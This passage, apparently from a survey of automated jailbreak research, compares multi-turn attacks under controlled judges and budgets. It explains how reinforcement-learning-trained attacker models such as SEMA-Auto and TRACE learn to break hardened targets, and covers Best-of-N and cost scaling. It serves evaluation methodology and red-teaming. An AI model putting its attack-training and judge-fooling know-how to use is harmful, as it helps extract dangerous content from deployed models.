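The checklist defines "success" much more clearly, but the models that apply it still make mistakes. In a pilot with 34 replies that people had labelled, the jury caught 19 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 14 harmless ones. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and Shen and colleagues treat the pilot only as a sanity check. But a false-positive rate anywhere near 36% would make a success rate close to 100% hard to interpret.

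### Five attacks with the same judges and budget

Zhang and colleagues measured how much judges and budgets affect the ranking of multi-turn attacks. They first ran five attacks with the settings from the original papers, allowing up to 50 interactions with the target, and counted successes with each attack's own judge. They then counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two were yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the third was a five-point judge adapted from X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (the later name of ActorAttack).

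For the budget test, they allowed every attack at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. These are the success rates in percent on 159 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the target:

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
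| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 30.8 | 19.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 79.3 | 17.6 |

Changing the judge affected Foot-in-the-Door most, cutting its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo lost less than ten points. The smaller budget reduced ActorBreaker's rate most, from 64.8% to 30.8%, because it could no longer start again with a different actor. Crescendo's rate rose by five points with the smaller budget. A smaller budget shouldn't improve an attack, so the rise is probably due to chance, and gaps of about five points between attacks may be too.

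With the judge and budget held constant across attacks, Crescendo had the highest success rate on GPT-4o, up from fourth of five under the original conditions. It also ranked first on two Llama 3 models. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, followed by Crescendo with 18.3%. Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% with its own judge and budget to 11.3% under the controlled conditions.

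The new ranking is also biased. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and some rejected replies may have been real successes that one judge missed. Foot-in-the-Door's lenient judge may also have hurt its results by accepting weak replies during the attack, when pressing further might have produced fuller answers. The ban on restarts holds back ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, so the ranking is good evidence only about which attack achieves the most in ten interactions.

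Single-message attacks have the same problem. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 32 points higher than a fixed fictional template when it could collect up to 25 replies and the template only one. When both could collect five, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one.

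### Why an in-loop judge inflates success

An in-loop judge usually decides when the attack ends. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a common rule, which counts the conversation as a success as soon as the judge gives any reply the top score. If the judge wrongly rejects a reply, the attacker gets another chance, but if it wrongly accepts one, the attack stops and the error goes into the results.

Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in twenty as a successful attack, and its errors are independent. Over ten harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, even though the target never produced anything harmful.

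Feng and colleagues tested how consistently judges accept the same reply. They took conversations that Crescendo and X-Teaming had ended as successes and gave the final replies to the same in-loop judges again, with the same settings. Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of them again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. Crescendo's judge scores replies from 0 to 100 and accepts those that score at least 80. Most of its reversals fell far below that threshold, with 71% scoring 0.

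Even a perfectly consistent judge can inflate the results if it has a systematic weakness, because an attack that stops when the judge accepts a reply will tend to find that weakness. TRACE and TROJail, two trained attackers, use the HarmBench classifier as their in-loop judge. Feng and colleagues gave the replies it had accepted to a different judge, which agreed on only 61.6% for TRACE and 51.6% for TROJail. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, AMT-X has this problem too, because the jury that grades its replies also steers the attack.

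Using a separate judge for the final count removes the most direct form of inflation. But it can also make an attack look less effective than it is, because the attacker may stop at a reply the final judge rejects or continue past one it would have accepted. The final judge may also make mistakes. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges become less reliable on replies to jailbreaks and on replies from unfamiliar models, so it is often unclear whether a new attack is better at getting past the target or only at fooling the judge.

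### GPT-6 Astra under two judges

These disagreements also affect results on current models. SEMA-Auto is an interactive attacker that stops on its own, without a judge in the loop. Feng and colleagues trained it directly against GPT-6 Astra, then tested it on the 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 38.4% of them when scored by the HarmBench classifier and 18.9% when scored by GPT-4o mini with written instructions.

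Both judges require an unambiguous, substantial answer that is harmful in itself, and both sets of instructions come from the HarmBench researchers. Their results still differ by a factor of two, so stating the criteria isn't enough to identify a judge. The choice of judge also affects how much SEMA-Auto appears to improve on SEMA, which was trained against Astra in the same way. SEMA-Auto leads by 12 points with the first judge and by 1.3 points, or about two requests, with the second.

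Agreement between judges doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. In a sample conversation published by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 declines to give working instructions and offers a "non-operational" version for a story instead. The attacker asks for clearer lists, GPT-5.4 tidies up its material, and all three judges count the final reply as a jailbreak. The paper prints only the beginning and end of each reply, so the middle may contain more harmful material, but the example shows why people need to read at least a sample of the replies counted as successes.

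### One attempt or any of several

A success rate can describe one attempt at each request or the best of several. If $s_i^{(n)}$ is the verdict on attempt $n$ at request $i$, the rate for $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \max_{n \le N} s_i^{(n)}.$$

ASR@1 measures the risk from one attempt, and ASR@10 the risk from ten. SEMA-Auto's ASR@10 against Astra was 74.2% by the HarmBench classifier, compared with an ASR@1 of 38.4%. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing one attack's ASR@10 with another's ASR@1 is not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to testing a new medicine by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. The difference wouldn't show which medicine was better, however large the trial.

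More attempts, like more turns, give the judge more chances to err. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Phrase matching marked at least one response to every request as a "success", and the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions did so for half of the requests. An attack's best-of-100 result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the result of repeating the plain requests.

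### What a reported success rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates have to be estimates of comparable quantities, and the judge has to measure those quantities accurately. To check this for a jailbreak, a reader needs to know:

- which forbidden requests the researchers used, and how many;
- the target's exact version, settings and any safeguards around it;
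- whether success means the absence of a refusal, a partial answer or a complete one;
- whether the judge read the last reply, every reply separately or the whole conversation;
- the judge's model, instructions and threshold, and how often it disagrees with people on similar replies;
- whether the same judge also steered the attack;
- the limits on turns, retries, restarts and strategies, including any turns the attacker deleted;
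- the number of attempts per request, and the result for plain requests with the same number;
- whether the attacker trained on this target or on these requests.

The higher Astra figure, for example, means that SEMA-Auto succeeded on 38.4% of 159 HarmBench requests after training against GPT-6 Astra on a different set of requests. It had one conversation of up to ten turns for each request, and the HarmBench classifier judged only the last reply.

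## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the attackers described so far work from instructions. GOAT's attacker receives seven techniques, X-Teaming's receives a plan, and systems with a library also receive notes on earlier attacks, but the language model that writes the messages doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attack a target many times and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make it more likely to write messages like the ones that worked.

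The simplest way to train an attacker model is to have it imitate successful attacks. Feng and colleagues compared this method with SEMA, their static attacker from February 2026, which they trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over three target models, the imitator succeeded on 31.0% of AdvBench requests, the best existing attack in the comparison on 46.2%, and SEMA on 80.1%.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker learns from scores instead of examples. It writes several different attacks on the same forbidden request, the researchers run each one against a target, and a judge scores the results. Training then makes the better attacks likelier and the worse ones less likely. SEMA and most later trained attackers use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attack with the others in its group, meaning the attacks on the same request. If attack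 $i$ scores $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread out. Training raises the probability of an attack with a positive advantage and lowers it for one with a negative advantage.

Suppose the attacker tries four approaches to the pancake recipe, and three score 0.1 while the fourth scores 0.9. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the fourth has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The attacker then becomes more likely to write attacks like the fourth. If all four had scored 0.1, every advantage would have been zero and the attacker would have learned nothing from this request. A target that almost never complies is therefore hard to learn from.

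### Rewards that keep the attack on its subject

A reinforcement-learning attacker learns whatever behavior earns a high score, even if that behavior doesn't produce a jailbreak. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues rewarded SEMA for any reply that contained no refusal. The attacker drifted entirely from its harmful intent and learned to ask completely harmless questions, an extreme case of intent drift. The attack never succeeded, even though the targets never refused.

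SEMA's normal reward rates the target's last reply on how well it matches the original request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The rating for the match multiplies the other two, so a long and detailed reply on the wrong subject earns very little. When the researchers removed the match from the reward, average success on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. (Both figures are below SEMA's 80.1% because this test used a smaller attacker.)

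The same paper's results suggest how large the problem is without training. Against GPT-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88.3% of AdvBench requests but succeeded on only 6.5%. SEMA avoided a refusal on 62.7% and succeeded on 36.0%, a much smaller gap but still 26.7 percentage points. The gap isn't a pure measure of drift, because some of the unsuccessful replies may have been on the subject but too vague to count.

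### Which message earned the success

SEMA gives every message in an attack the same advantage. If a five-message attack succeeds, training makes all five messages more likely, including any that didn't contribute to the success. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, measured how much individual turns contribute. They removed one earlier exchange from a finished conversation, kept the attacker's last message and asked the target for a new final reply. In successful attacks, 52.9% of the removed turns were redundant because the attack still worked without them, while removing one of the other 47.1% made the new reply harmless. In failed attacks, removing a turn made the attack succeed 5.9% of the time and otherwise made no difference.

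This is some of the more direct evidence that accumulated context helps an attack, because the attacker's last message stayed the same. But a target can reply differently on a second try even when the conversation is unchanged, so chance probably accounts for some of the 47.1%. A last message that refers to a missing exchange may also stop making sense.

He and colleagues used this test to train TRACE, an interactive attacker. In a successful conversation, a message gets more credit if removing it makes the final reply less harmful. A failed conversation has no success for a removal to undo, so TRACE compares each message with those at the same stage of successful conversations. It assigns more blame to a message that is off topic, or unusually blunt or mild for its stage. It also applies a small penalty for a refusal.

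The stage matters because successful attacks tended to open with harmless messages and become more harmful later. In failed attacks, the harmful purpose was often clear too early, or the messages stayed harmless to the end. An attacker could often recover from an early refusal by Qwen2.5-7B, but rarely from one by GPT-oss-20B.

To see what each part of the method contributed, He and colleagues trained a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, separately against three open models. These are the average success rates on three sets of requests, with one attempt of up to five turns:

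| Version of the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 72.4% |
| With credit for turns in successful attacks | 77.5% |
| With blame for turns in failed attacks as well | 81.6% |
| Full TRACE, with the penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

Plain reinforcement learning added 43 points, and the refinements to credit assignment together added fewer than 13. The HarmBench classifier both provided the training reward and scored the attacks, which may inflate these results, though TRACE also beat earlier attacks under two other judges.

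*MJ* gives each message two kinds of credit, without removing any turns. A judge scores every reply during training. Immediate credit depends on how the reply to the message compares with replies at the same turn in the group's other conversations, and future credit depends on how the later replies compare. For example, a question about eggs that gets an ordinary reply but leads to half a recipe two turns later earns little immediate credit and a lot of future credit. A message never gets credit for progress made before it.

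The researchers trained MJ's attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on that model and three others. With three attempts of up to five turns each, and success on any reply counting, its success rate averaged 98.3%, compared with 86.6% for SEMA. With one attempt and only the last reply counting, MJ scored 71.4% against Llama-3.1-8B and SEMA scored 71.1%. On a group of four other models, MJ led by 57.2% to 43.9%.

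The first comparison favors MJ because MJ's training rewards a harmful reply at any turn, while SEMA's training rewards one only at the last turn. Among successful attacks, MJ first succeeded at turn 1.7 on average and SEMA at turn 3.1. The size of MJ's lead against the model it was trained to attack therefore depends almost entirely on how successes are counted and how many attempts are allowed, but MJ leads on unfamiliar models under both counting rules.

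In a third study, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of a finished attack is necessary. They sent only the last few messages of an attack to the target in a new conversation, then looked for the shortest ending that reached the same score. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, about half of the messages were enough on average. The true figure may be higher, because each shorter ending they tried was another chance to reach that score by luck.

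TROJail's training normally rewards every message equally for the final outcome. When they changed it to give less credit to messages before the necessary ending, success rose in all nine combinations of target and request set, by 6.9 points on average. Giving those messages *no* credit for the outcome raised success in five combinations and lowered it in four. An early message can be unnecessary for replaying an attack but still have helped the attacker find the later messages.

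### Collapse onto a few attacks

Once an attacker model finds an approach that works, training leads it to use that approach more often and try fewer alternatives. If success is the only reward, the attacker can end up repeating nearly the same attack. A developer who tests a model with such an attacker will keep finding the same weakness.

Song and colleagues built CoFiBreak to prevent this. It adds two rewards for diversity to SEMA's reward. The first is higher for attacks that use strategies that are rare among the other attacks in their group, based on a model's labels of the strategies in each message. The second is higher for attacks that differ in content, such as the persona, the framing or the format they ask for, because an attacker could otherwise switch between named strategies while reusing most of its text.

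Only attacks that already work reasonably well are eligible for these rewards. When Song and colleagues removed this condition in a test on 30 HarmBench requests, the attacks became more varied, but the success rate for a single attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

The variety of an attacker's strategies is hard to measure with embeddings, because embeddings reflect the request more than the strategy. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request, then calculated the average distance between pairs of messages at the same turn. On AdvBench, CoFiBreak scored 0.363 and SEMA 0.174. TROJail was nearly as varied as CoFiBreak, at 0.340, but against Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded on 65.8% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 98.8% for CoFiBreak.

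CoFiBreak's high score is partly a result of its training, which rewards a very similar kind of distance. Song and colleagues' other measure is more convincing. They labelled successful attacks using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies and counted the different strategies that appeared. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare strategy. CoFiBreak used 1.6 times as many strategies as SEMA against Claude Opus 4.6, 1.9 times as many against GPT-5 mini and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

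The extra variety didn't make the attacker less successful. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the model that both attackers trained on, CoFiBreak succeeded in one attempt on 82.7% of AdvBench requests and 68.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 77.2% and 70.6% for SEMA. In the 30-request test, removing the diversity reward for strategies lowered the single-attempt success rate to 57.3%, and removing the one for content lowered it to 60.0%. Perhaps variety keeps the attacker searching for longer during training, but 30 requests are too few to be confident about differences of this size.

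### Learning when to stop

A static attacker like SEMA can't stop early or change its approach during the conversation, and most interactive attackers need an in-loop judge to detect success. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues introduced a third kind, which they call *autonomous*. Their attacker, SEMA-Auto, reads each reply and decides without an in-loop judge whether to stop or send another message.

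They compared these designs on AdvBench with five target models. All three trained attackers in the table had practised on only one of the five, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attacker | Type | What ends the attack | Average turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Static, trained | The end of its plan | 7.0 | 74.5% |
| X-Teaming | Interactive, untrained | In-loop judge or turn limit | 3.1 | 50.0% |
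| TRACE | Interactive, trained | In-loop judge or turn limit | 4.0 | 53.5% |
| SEMA-Auto | Autonomous, trained | Its own decision or turn limit | 2.7 | 82.6% |

SEMA-Auto's successful attacks took a median of two turns, while its failures averaged 5.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both attackers had trained against, SEMA did slightly better, by 79.0% to 77.5%, so the advantage of reading the replies appeared only on models that the attackers hadn't trained against. The two attackers also started from different base models, which may explain part of the difference between them.

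The low number of turns depends partly on what counted as a success during training. When Feng and colleagues varied that standard, the attacker trained on a lenient standard averaged 1.02 turns, and the one trained on the strictest averaged 2.47. The attackers ended training with almost the same reward. An attack may therefore be short because the attacker learned to stop at a weaker result, as well as because the target complied quickly.

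Teaching the attacker when to stop was surprisingly difficult. Before training, the base model was poor at telling success from failure. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the request but included a disclaimer. Reversing the order in which the instructions listed stopping and continuing changed its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%, so the wording of the instructions seemed to matter more than the target's reply.

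Ordinary reinforcement learning made this worse. Within the first one or two updates, the attacker began to make the same decision every time, which Feng and colleagues call *decision collapse*. It either always stopped, which made it a single-message attacker, or always continued until it had used every turn. Which of these happened depended on the random seed, and the attacker never recovered.

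The researchers tried adding a bonus for stopping after a success and a penalty for extra turns, but neither reliably prevented the collapse. A bonus can't reverse the collapse because the advantage depends on score differences within a group of attacks. If no attack in the group ever stops, none receives the bonus, and the advantages carry no information about stopping. The attacker would have to stop at least occasionally to learn that stopping can raise its score.

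Blocking the reward's direct effect on the decision didn't prevent the collapse either, because training on the rest of the attacker's messages also changed how it decided. This suggests that the model had barely learned to make this decision, so almost any update could destroy what it had learned.

Feng and colleagues solved the problem by using reinforcement learning to teach the attacker to write messages, and labelled examples to teach it when to stop. The examples show the correct decision after each reply, and the attacker trains on them both before and during reinforcement learning. On a test where a collapsed attacker would score 50%, accuracy rose from 59.7% with reinforcement learning alone to as much as 92.1%. The attacks also became more successful.

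SEMA-Auto doesn't use a judge during an attack, but its training labels came from another model's scores, so it has learned that model's standard of success and probably some of its mistakes.

### Results against hardened models

Training matters most on models that resist the older attacks. Feng and colleagues tested eight untrained attacks on four such models, along with three trained attackers. They *counter-trained* these three, which means that each attacker practised against the model it would later face. The table gives success rates in percent on HarmBench, with one attempt per request and the HarmBench classifier judging the last reply:

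| Target model | Best untrained attack | TRACE | SEMA | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2 (Crescendo) | 54.1 | 61.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 (Foot-in-the-Door) | 39.0 | 40.9 | 53.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5 (Crescendo) | 27.7 | 54.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 (X-Teaming) | 3.8 | 26.4 | 38.4 |

No untrained attack had a success rate above 6.3% on GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the four models. SEMA-Auto reached 38.4%, though a stricter judge halves that figure. Training against the target itself was essential, because attackers trained only against Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 19.5% on any of the four models.

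Counter-training does not guarantee success, though. TRACE reached only 3.8% on Astra, less than X-Teaming did with no training, and Feng and colleagues report that it failed to learn effective attacks. Astra may have refused so consistently that most attacks in a group scored about the same, leaving TRACE little to learn from. SEMA and SEMA-Auto use a reward that separately rates the match, harm and detail of a reply, which may make partial progress easier to recognise. The three attackers differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

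The comparison also favours the trained attackers because they had practised extensively on the target before the test, without any equivalent preparation for the untrained attacks. Several of the untrained attacks also used old models to write their messages, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Vicuna-13B. A current model following the same instructions might do considerably better, so 6.3% is a poor estimate of the most an untrained attacker could achieve against Astra.

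Untrained attacks still work on some other recent models. In Wei, Lee and Erichson's experiments, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 46.5% of HarmBench requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna. ActorBreaker succeeded on 26.4%, 11.3% and 8.2%, respectively.

Better search can provide some of the improvement without training. Continuing failed conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna for another five turns raised X-Teaming's success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%. Returning to the most promising point and dropping the messages that weren't needed to reach it raised the rate to 33.9%. This method uses extra queries to work out which messages it can drop. The judge that chose the restarting point also counted the successes, which may have inflated the result.

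### What training adds to a list of strategies

Some trained attackers still choose from a fixed list of tactics. At each turn, the attacker in *PsychJail* (2026) writes an analysis of the target's last reply, chooses one of 40 named persuasion tactics, and writes a message that applies it. Reinforcement learning can't add tactics to the list, so it can only improve how the attacker analyzes replies, chooses tactics and writes messages.

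SEMA has no such list, but, like AutoDAN-Turbo, it may get its strategies from its base model's training data. Song and colleagues were also able to label the successful attacks of both SEMA and CoFiBreak using a catalogue of existing strategies. A fixed catalogue can't reveal new strategies, so the labels don't rule out that the attackers invented some, but the results can be explained without invention.

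The trained attackers seem to have learned mainly how to carry out an attack. A list of strategies can include a fictional setting, but it doesn't specify how explicit the request in the second message can be against GPT-oss-20B. TRACE learned this kind of timing from the target's reactions, and SEMA-Auto learned to recognise when it had already succeeded.

SEMA-Auto's base model often failed to build on an approach that was already working. After it received a reply that was close to a success, its next message led to a worse reply 65.7% of the time and a better one 23.1% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous message almost unchanged or get distracted when the target suggested something safer. A longer list of strategies wouldn't necessarily have fixed this.

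Training against particular targets can make up for an attacker's large disadvantage in general ability. In He and colleagues' tests, TRACE averaged 85.0% with an attacker of only three billion parameters, while X-Teaming averaged 38.4% with GPT-4o as its attacker, although X-Teaming wrote explicit plans. The small model had been trained against the same targets used in the tests, so the gap doesn't show that it was a better attacker in general.

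Researchers could test how much of what a trained attacker learns can be put into words. A model would describe the strategies in the attacker's successful conversations, and an untrained copy of the attacker would receive those descriptions. A second untrained copy would receive both the descriptions and the conversations. All three attackers would then get the same number of attempts at new requests. If the first copy matched the trained attacker, training would mainly have found good strategies. If only the second copy did, the advantage would lie in details that the descriptions left out. If both fell well short, the trained attacker would have learned something that descriptions and examples can't easily convey.

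## How automation changes cost and scale

Automation could help an attacker cover more forbidden requests, make more attempts at each one, manage with less skill, or spend less money and time on each success. A method may provide some of these gains without the others. A template can be reused for any number of requests at almost no cost, but someone has to write a good one first. SEMA-Auto, a trained attack model that determines when to stop, gets answers quickly, but training it takes expertise and expensive hardware.

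How much each gain matters also depends on who is attacking. A developer testing a model wants to cover many subjects, while a criminal may need only one answer.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack on a request succeeds with probability $p$, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If $p = 0.1$, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 65%, and 22 attempts bring this to 90%.

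It is tempting to apply the same formula to a whole list of requests, but that overstates the effect of repetition because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests on a list have $p = 0.2$ and the other half can never succeed. The average success rate for one attempt is still 10%, but ten attempts now reach only 45%, and no number of attempts can exceed 50%. For a list of $R$ requests with success chances $p_1, \dots, p_R$, the expected rate is

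$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts is highest when every request is equally hard. The average success rate for one attempt therefore gives only an upper limit on the success rate for ten.

SEMA-Auto's results fit this pattern. Feng and colleagues trained it separately against each of four models and tested it on the 159 HarmBench requests. These are the success rates in percent under two judges, the HarmBench classifier and the stricter GPT-4o mini:

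| Target model | Classifier, 1 attempt | Classifier, 10 attempts | GPT-4o mini, 1 attempt | GPT-4o mini, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.5 | 99.4 | 28.9 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 95.6 | 28.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.5 | 91.8 | 34.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4 | 74.2 | 18.9 | 56.0 |

GPT-5.4 resisted nearly half of the attacks when the attacker had one attempt, but an attacker with ten would get past it on all but 13 of the 159 requests, at least according to the classifier. A developer who saw only the single-attempt figure might think the model moderately safe. The two figures come from separate runs, so they don't match exactly, but the gains are far too large for that to explain them.

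Some requests are evidently much harder than others, even for an attacker that has practised on the target. If every request had been equally hard, ten attempts against Astra would have succeeded on about 99% of them, as judged by the classifier. The actual figure was 74.2%, and all ten attempts failed on the other 41 requests. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the same assumption gives 88%, but the actual figure was 56.0%.

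Repeating an ineffective attack also helps little. TRACE, a trained attacker that never learned to attack Astra effectively, raised its success rate only from 3.8% with one attempt to 9.4% with ten. If every test case had been equally difficult, ten attempts would have raised it to 32%.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known study of repetition, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), used no attacker model. The researchers made small random changes to the text of a forbidden request, such as altering the capitalization, and sent each version to the target until it gave a harmful answer or they had made 10,000 attempts. They read every reply that their automated judge had flagged, to remove false positives.

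With 10,000 attempts, the method succeeded on 89% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, the rate against Claude was 41%. Claude answered only 0.6% of the same requests when asked once without any changes. The growth in success with more attempts is more interesting than the percentages themselves, which are weak evidence about current models because the models tested are old.

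Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the target. Suppose $b = 0.3$ and 100 attempts succeed on half of the requests. The formula then gives 71% for 1,000 attempts and 84% for 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, 1,000 attempts would already have reached 99.9%. Success grows more slowly in practice because the easy requests fall first and leave the hard ones behind.

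The growth was regular enough that the researchers could use the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the text results for 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate what an attacker with a larger budget might achieve, although a curve that fits 10,000 attempts may not hold for a million.

The study also provides direct evidence that difficulty depends partly on the request. When the researchers ranked requests by the number of attempts each one needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard on one model was usually hard on another.

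Plain repetition explains only part of the method's success. Across 500 attempts, changing the text succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as resending the original request, depending on the model. But the altered texts were not reliable jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful texts at the ordinary level of randomness, they got another harmful answer only about 30% of the time. A success therefore usually depends on a lucky reply as well as the altered text, which makes the method more useful to someone who needs an answer once than to someone who wants a jailbreak to sell or share.

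The method became far more efficient when the researchers combined it with another attack, placing a long series of example conversations before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Adding it to the repeated random changes cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. (The paper reports a 28-fold improvement, but these figures give 22-fold.) In the first formula, the prefix raises $p$, and when $p$ is small, doubling it helps about as much as doubling the number of attempts. Raising $p$ is also the main reason to use an attacker model. Each attempt takes more computation than random capitalization, but far fewer attempts are needed.

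### How much the attacker's ability matters

Progress in AI should make jailbreaks easier if better attackers need fewer attempts, but the targets are also improving. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs to find out how these two effects balance.

The researchers used four attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench requests. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request, and they kept the best attack's result for each pair of attacker and target models. Models with safety training often refuse to write jailbreaks, so they first trained the refusals out of all 22 attacker models. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

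Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues converted each exam score $m$ to $\text{logit}(m) = \log\frac{m}{1-m}$, which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, and defined the capability gap as

$$\delta = \text{logit}(m_{\text{attacker}}) - \text{logit}(m_{\text{target}}).$$

Their typical curve is

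$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

When the attacker and the target have the same exam score, the gap $\delta$ is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% on the exam and the target scores 80%, $\delta$ is about −0.9 and the predicted rate is 9%.

The curve is an average, and individual models can depart from it. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. An exam score is also a crude measure of an attacker's ability to persuade a model. Attackers' scores on social-science questions predicted their success better than their scores on science and engineering did. This might mean that persuasion matters, but Panfilov and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

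They also warned that the curve might fail for weak models trained specifically to attack, and SEMA-Auto shows that it can. Its attacker has only seven billion parameters, and Astra is a far more capable model. For a hypothetical attacker with an exam score of 50% and a target with 90%, the curve predicts a success rate of about 1%, even with 25 attempts. SEMA-Auto, which had practised on Astra, succeeded 38.4% of the time with one attempt.

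This exception is narrower than it looks, because a small attacker did about as poorly as the curve would suggest when it hadn't practiced against the target. When Feng and colleagues trained SEMA-Auto only against Llama-3.1-8B, its HarmBench success rate was 10.1% on GPT-oss-120B, 7.5% on GPT-5.4 and 2.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A capable attacker model might also remove the need for human skill. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in private text before replying. In each test, an attacker model received written instructions and one of 70 forbidden requests, then held a ten-turn conversation with one of nine target models without further help. Three judge models rated each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance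 that a layperson could follow.

The paper's headline attack success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded. If each pairing had an independent 10% chance of success on a request, at least one of the 36 would succeed 97.7% of the time. Real pairings aren't independent, but the example shows that the headline rate is a poor guide to how often any one pairing succeeds.

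The separate results for each attacker and target are more informative, though they still combine several conversations. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top score from at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, compared with 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. At least one attacker obtained a top score from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from GPT-4o on 61.43%, and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86% (two of 70).

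The attack seems to have caused most of these successes. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the target models, even the weakest model gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their setup was simple, with no training, planning software or library of strategies. But the instructions listed persuasive strategies, and the researchers found that the attacking models mostly stuck to them and showed little creativity of their own. The person running the attack therefore needed less skill because the person who wrote the instructions had supplied some of it. Anyone can reuse the instructions, so jailbreaking still becomes easier for non-experts, but the study doesn't show that a model can replace the expert who worked out what to try.

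Both 2025 studies are now out of date. Their hardest targets included o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer models resist untrained attackers even better, as Astra did in Feng and colleagues' tests. But attackers have also improved. If Panfilov and colleagues are right that the gap between attacker and target matters most, a fair test would use current models for both.

### The price of a success

Developing an automated attack costs a fixed amount, $F$, and each success then costs some further amount, $v$. Over $n$ successes, the average cost is

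$$\frac{F}{n} + v.$$

Trained attackers make much more sense for a developer who wants thousands of jailbreaks to test a model than for a person who wants one answer. The developer can spread $F$ over all those jailbreaks, so it adds almost nothing to each one.

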